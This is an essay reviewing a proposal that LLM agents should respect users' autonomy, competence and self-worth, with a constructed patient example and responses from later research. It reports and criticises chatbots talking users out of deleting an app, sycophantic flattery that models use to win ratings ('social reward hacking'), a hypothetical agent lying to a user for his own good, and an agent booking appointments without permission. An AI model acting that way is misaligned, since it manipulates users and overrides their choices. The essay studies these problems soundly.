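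Alberts reviewed 15 papers that applied self-determination theory to technology for changing behaviour, and her findings are a reason for caution about that translation. Researchers in this field sometimes assumed that any social feature supported relatedness, without measuring whether it did. A constitution's writers could make the same mistake by assuming that "Would you like me to continue?" always supports autonomy. Someone who has answered that question twenty times in an afternoon may not feel that it supports theirs.

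A second proposal gives users more control over what the system assumes about them. The agent would display its guesses in ordinary language, such as "enjoys rap music" or "is politically left-leaning", and users could correct them. Users could also state their goals and values, so the system would need to infer less. In Alberts's earlier study, 13% of survey respondents and five of the eleven interviewees wanted more control over how systems spoke to them.

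The third is selective memory. The agent would search past conversations for dislikes and emotional triggers, and keep only what the user would expect it to remember or what would do the most harm if forgotten. In *Keep It InMind*, a short profile worked better than a searchable store of notes, which gives this idea some support. Selection still leaves a privacy problem, because it produces a compact file of the things about which a person feels most vulnerable.

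Finally, designers can sometimes show respect by replacing the conversation with menus and icons. Users then don't have to deal with an agent that seems to have feelings, and they can see what the system can do instead of having to guess what to ask a chatbot and how to phrase it.

### A constructed example: the missed physiotherapy

In an invented case, Ruth is recovering from a knee operation and uses an LLM agent that can read her calendar and her messages from the clinic. She has missed her last three physiotherapy sessions. The clinic will close her file on Friday unless she makes another appointment, and it has an opening on Thursday. In the spring, Ruth told the agent that a physiotherapist called Martin had mocked her weight. The agent could rebook her in a few seconds.

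Under the autonomy duties, the agent may not do so without Ruth's permission. It also may not try to make her feel guilty, for example by telling her how worried it has been. Self-determination theory suggests that guilt might get her to the clinic this week but would be unlikely to keep her going back. The agent should not assume that she has become lazy either, because she may be in pain, short of money or already seeing someone else.

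The agent should respect Ruth's competence by telling her about Friday's deadline without lecturing her on the benefits of exercise, which she has surely heard about from her surgeon. It should remember what she said about Martin and avoid suggesting him, out of regard for her self-worth. A reasonable message would be: "The clinic will close your file on Friday. There is a place on Thursday with Priya. Shall I book it?" Ruth should also be able to tell the agent to stop mentioning physiotherapy.

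Even this message is a compromise between waiting for permission and taking initiative. Ruth did not ask for help, so under a strict reading of the competence duties the agent would stay silent while she lost her place. If she has not replied by Friday, the agent must either book without permission or let the deadline pass. Booking is easy to undo, while getting back into the clinic may take months, but her silence may mean that she does not want the appointment.

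The definition's philosophical sources support different answers here. Seymour and colleagues discuss a smart thermostat that stops its owner from setting the temperature dangerously low, which she might do to save money. On a Kantian view, a system should not override a person's choice even when it predicts that the choice will harm her. Care respect might require the system to act on her needs against her stated wishes. Seymour and colleagues add that supporters of care respect do not favour paternalism as such, but doubt that people who depend on one another can avoid interfering in each other's lives. Ruth's case is harder in one way, because the agent does not know whether she has made a choice.

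The agent's memory creates a second conflict. It can help Ruth only because it monitors her calendar, and it can be tactful only because it has kept a painful story for months. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery recognise that constant surveillance can make people feel objectified or controlled, even when they have consented to the use of their data. If the agent explains that it chose Priya because of Martin, it may embarrass Ruth and remind her how much it knows, but if it gives no reason, she cannot tell that it is using the story. One participant in Alberts's earlier study asked that a listening device at least "hide in the bushes over there", yet 40% of the survey respondents wanted machines to be open about their intentions and capacities. A profile that Ruth can read and edit would help, although reading it might make her feel watched.

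The paper gives no rule for ranking the duties when they conflict. This is understandable in a set of prompts, and good nurses also balance care against autonomy without a formula. But Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery criticised broader accounts of respect for leaving designers to weigh one sense against another, and their own account leaves a similar problem with the duties. The omission becomes more serious once a developer puts the duties into a constitution, because the agent then has to act even when two of them conflict.

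In 2018, Van Kleek and colleagues offered at least a partial ranking, holding that care for a user should ultimately give way to her ability to understand and influence her own circumstances. By that rule, the agent should make sure Ruth knows about the deadline and accept her decision if she says no. The rule does not settle what the agent should do if she never opens the message.

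## How has the proposal been received, and does it withstand objections?

At least two later papers co-written by Google DeepMind researchers cite *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* in passing. Nobody appears to have published a sustained critique of it, so anyone testing the proposal has to draw on arguments about related questions and later evidence of how people respond to chatbots.

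### Citations and later work

*The Code That Binds Us* (2024), which Keeling and Alberts wrote with Arianna Manzini, Iason Gabriel and others, is the closest thing to a sequel. It asks which relationships between people and AI assistants are appropriate. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues summarise its answer in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025): the relationship should benefit the user, respect her autonomy, show appropriate care and support her long-term flourishing. Respecting her autonomy includes letting her control how intense the relationship becomes and not encouraging excessive dependence. The duties listed by Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery do not mention dependence, and an agent could fulfil all of them while becoming a lonely user's only conversation partner.

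The article by Gabriel and colleagues in *Nature*, which has only seven references, does not cite the 2024 paper on respect, even though Keeling is an author of both. It does discuss how much an agent should ask before it acts, a question the paper left open. Suppose a lawyer tells her assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant does not realise that only the in-house team should see it. Constant questions would prevent such mistakes but defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues suggest checking in before high-stakes decisions. This is more workable than asking permission for everything, if the agent can tell when the stakes are high.

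According to Alberts's CV, the project she led at Google in 2023 sparked a growing area of research now called "socioaffective alignment". The term comes from *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), where it means making AI systems serve human goals while taking into account how user and system influence each other. Kirk and colleagues worry mainly about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. For example, chatbots from the companion service Replika have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

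Like Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, Kirk and colleagues explain social reactions to machines by social cues and perceived agency, and use basic psychological needs as a guide to treating people well. But they keep relatedness as the third need, whereas the proposal has self-worth. Kirk and colleagues also stress that a user's goals can change through her dealings with the system. This is a problem for any ethics built on permission, because asking someone what she wants protects her less if the agent has shaped what she wants.

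The dates fit Alberts's claim, since her paper went online in January 2024. Kirk and colleagues cite it once, for the argument that ethical analysis should focus on interactions, and separately cite her study of annoying notifications. But they credit the theory of basic needs to Ryan and Deci, trace the word "socioaffective" to developmental psychology, and do not name Alberts among the seven people they thank. Gabriel had written *The Code That Binds Us* with her, so her ideas may have reached the group without being cited. The published evidence shows that they knew her work, but not that it prompted theirs.

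Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without citing the paper. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that how an AI system should behave depends on its social role, such as tutor or companion. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that safety depends on where a relationship is heading as well as on individual outputs, because the same sympathetic reply may console one user, trap another and strengthen a third's delusion. Their seven principles for humanlike AI include respect. These papers start from the psychology of relationships and the philosophy of vulnerability, so they give the general approach some independent support.

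Xu and colleagues also want any assessment of a user's vulnerability to expire when the situation passes, because storing it turns a temporary difficulty into a label. This conflicts with one of the duties proposed by Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, who want agents to remember users' insecurities and traumas. The two positions can be reconciled if the agent remembers what a user said, such as that she would rather not discuss her divorce, without recording a judgment that she is emotionally fragile.

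### Respect for AI systems

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for the point that Western culture mostly moralises the kind of respect that people deserve simply as persons. They then reverse the proposal's question by asking what it would mean to treat an AI with respect.

Leibo and colleagues base their answer on an unusual view of personhood. They regard it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns for practical reasons and can split up. Under maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when the owner is out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. On this view, recognition respect for an AI would mean giving due weight to its role, its capabilities and whatever rights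 and responsibilities society had assigned to it. Leibo and colleagues are less sure about appraisal respect, but suggest that an AI might earn it by doing its job exceptionally well.

This points to a side effect of agents fulfilling their duties towards users, though it doesn't count for or against the duties themselves. American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq gave names and battlefield promotions to their Packbots, a type of military robot, and risked their lives to protect them, even though they knew the machines could not suffer. An agent that is always considerate may attract similar loyalty. Leibo and colleagues warn that developers have commercial reasons to encourage such attachments, and that the attachments will cause conflict between people.

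### Comparison with developers' rules

The companies that build LLM agents now publish their own accounts of how the models should behave. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and counts unrequested lecturing as a fault. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they cannot make it demean users in ways those users would not want. The 2024 paper similarly rules out baby talk and overfamiliar language unless the user asks for them.

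OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which include human agency and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that it also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery likewise preferred to convey the spirit of respectful treatment, because people can easily subvert a checklist. But OpenAI puts faithfulness to human intent first and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, whereas the paper starts from psychological needs, which users rarely put into instructions.

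These similarities are not evidence that either company borrowed from the paper. Respect for autonomy has been a standard principle of medical ethics for decades, and all three could have taken it from that field.

### Can a machine without attitudes show respect?

Dina Babushkina argued in *What Does It Mean for a Robot to Be Respectful?* (2022) that robots can be respectful or disrespectful only as mediators that reveal the attitudes of the people behind them. She defines respect for persons as a commitment to the values that make someone a person, such as intellect, autonomy and personal integrity, and a robot cannot commit itself to anything. On her view, if a care robot talks down to a patient, the people who made or deployed it are the ones being disrespectful.

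Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery reply that this makes sense for machines with scripted behaviour but is less useful for language models. A language model produces sentences that its designers did not write and cannot fully control, and it seems intelligent enough for users to feel slighted regardless of anyone's intentions. They therefore assess how the system behaves.

The point about control is weaker than it looks, because people can be responsible for things they did not foresee in detail. Gabriel and colleagues recount that in 2022 an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and that a tribunal later held the airline to the offer. Babushkina could make a similar argument about condescension. If a company learns that its agent patronises older customers and leaves it unchanged, that shows the company's own attitude toward them.

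The better reason for judging an agent's behaviour is that somebody has to discover that the agent patronises people before anyone can assign blame, and interviewing the designers will not reveal it. This reason is compatible with Babushkina's view if the developer owes the duties and the agent's conduct determines whether the developer has met them.

Another version of the objection concerns the user. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* argues that people may offend against their own dignity by dealing with chatbots as persons. This argument is part of a wider debate. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of humanlike chatbots. Some of the studies hold that relationships with imitation persons are inauthentic and so compromise self-respect. Only six of the 22 were empirical, so the debate is mainly philosophical.

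Ferrario and colleagues found one reply, that such imitation may be acceptable when users knowingly take part in make-believe. A woman who thanks a chatbot as she might thank a game character has not mistaken it for a person. But knowing how a system works does not always remove the feeling of dealing with someone, as women who built their own companions told Feng and colleagues.

A better defence of the proposal is that most of its duties require no imitation. An agent can ask permission, mention a deadline and avoid a painful subject without claiming to feel anything. The exception is the apology that the duties allow when an agent learns from its mistake, because an apology implies remorse and an agent can learn without feeling any. The agent could instead say "I have corrected this and will remember it", which would give the user the same assurance without the pretence.

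### Feeling respected and being respected

As worded, the duties require an agent to affirm a person's *sense* of autonomy, competence and self-worth, which a skilled flatterer can do while making the person less capable. No critic seems to have raised this objection against the paper.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing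 to use it again.

Trusting a chatbot is not quite the same as feeling respected by it, and the experiments measured what people intended to do about their conflicts, not what they later did. Even so, training an agent to maximise users' ratings of respect would probably produce one that flatters them, an example of what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, raise a similar concern about competence. They used the three basic needs of self-determination theory to analyse 5,370 posts from eleven Reddit communities about AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. Many users said that chatbots helped them cope. One relied on them for help with anxiety and alcoholism despite seeing a psychologist, and hoped that the characters would never change. The researchers conclude that such conversations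 may help people feel capable, but that this feeling is often provisional and potentially misleading, because users may become dependent or put off seeking professional help.

That conclusion is an interpretation of what people wrote. The researchers did not measure how well anyone coped, and they caution that people who post on Reddit may not be typical users. Some posts describe gains. One user, whose chatbot habit had begun to interfere with work, told a favourite character to act as an accountability partner and found it easier to stop chatting. The user said this worked only because they had set the limits themselves.

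Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery can answer part of the objection with their own list of duties, because an agent that hid the weaknesses of someone's case would break the duty to communicate relevant facts. Xu and colleagues offer a firmer principle, which they call epistemic respect, that an agent must not manipulate what people believe, even for their own good. Kirk and colleagues add that competence includes the ability to change one's behaviour and surroundings, and that supporting it may mean some discomfort now for the sake of later growth.

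The simplest fix is to require agents to support people's actual competence and an accurate sense of it. This would make respect harder to measure, because a questionnaire about feelings cannot be used to tell a good teacher from a flatterer. Gabriel and colleagues recommend long-term randomised trials. Such a trial could compare how well users of two agents handle a disagreement or a household budget after six months, without the agents' help.

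### Is respect only a way to avoid harm?

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery do not discuss a problem with grounding respect in measurable benefits instead of dignity. If disrespect is wrong because it damages wellbeing, it is hard to explain why harmless disrespect is wrong.

Imagine that an agent persuades a lonely man to join a choir by inventing a neighbour who hopes to see him there. He loves the choir and never learns of the lie. He sings better, makes friends and feels that he chose all this himself, so his three basic needs are better satisfied than before. A Kantian would say that the agent wronged him by bypassing his judgement, but it is hard to reach that conclusion from a theory based on benefits.

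The objection also casts doubt on how new the proposal is. Because the paper defines harm broadly, a defender of the HHH criteria could accept every duty it lists as advice on how to be harmless. The duties would still be useful, since current evaluations overlook much of what they cover, but they would not be a separate standard.

The best reply is to apply the test of wellbeing to general policies instead of single acts, which philosophers call rule consequentialism. This approach suits AI agents unusually well, because a developer decides how one system will treat millions of people. A policy of deceiving users whenever the agent expects them to benefit would surely do more harm than good, since the agent would often misjudge what would benefit them and nobody could trust its invitations. The lie to the lonely man is then wrong because it follows a bad policy, even though he benefited.

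Alternatively, the psychology could show which kinds of treatment support people as persons, while the reason for treating them that way remains Kantian. This would explain the choir case more directly, but it would rely on the disputed idea of dignity that Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery hoped to avoid.

Leibo and colleagues suggest keeping dignity without the metaphysics, by treating it as a social practice that people adopted after painful experience of how easily cruelty follows once someone describes a group as mere means. On this account, an appeal to dignity is supposed to end the argument, so nobody needs to measure the victim's wellbeing first. This makes dignity depend on what a community recognises, which is a weakness because communities have often refused to recognise some of their own members as full persons.

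### Universal needs and particular people

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery also seem to contradict themselves. They criticise the universal principles that guide most AI ethics, yet they rely on universal needs and on a form of respect that everyone deserves equally. Nobody seems to have published this objection or the one about outcomes.

Most of the contradiction disappears once we distinguish needs from ways of meeting them. Everyone needs food, but doctors prescribe different diets to different people. Similarly, treating competence as a universal need does not require ignoring who is listening, as evaluators often do when they apply the HHH criteria.

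The difficulty also affects the more specific duties, such as speaking politely and professionally by default. Earp and colleagues give reasons to doubt that one default suits every role. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and that he should seek help elsewhere. This reply would seem like a malfunction in a mental health app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. They also point out that human teachers combine care with authority, and sometimes override what a pupil wants now to help the pupil later.

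Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery can accept a good deal of this, since they let users negotiate how an agent speaks to them and say that expectations vary with its role. Authority is harder to fit into their proposal, because an agent that overrides its user acts on her behalf without her permission. Earp and colleagues suggest letting competent adults authorise this in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Ruth, the patient in the earlier example, could have told her agent in the spring to book any appointment she was about to lose. Her silence on Friday would then matter much less, although she would have had to foresee the problem while she was still keeping her appointments.
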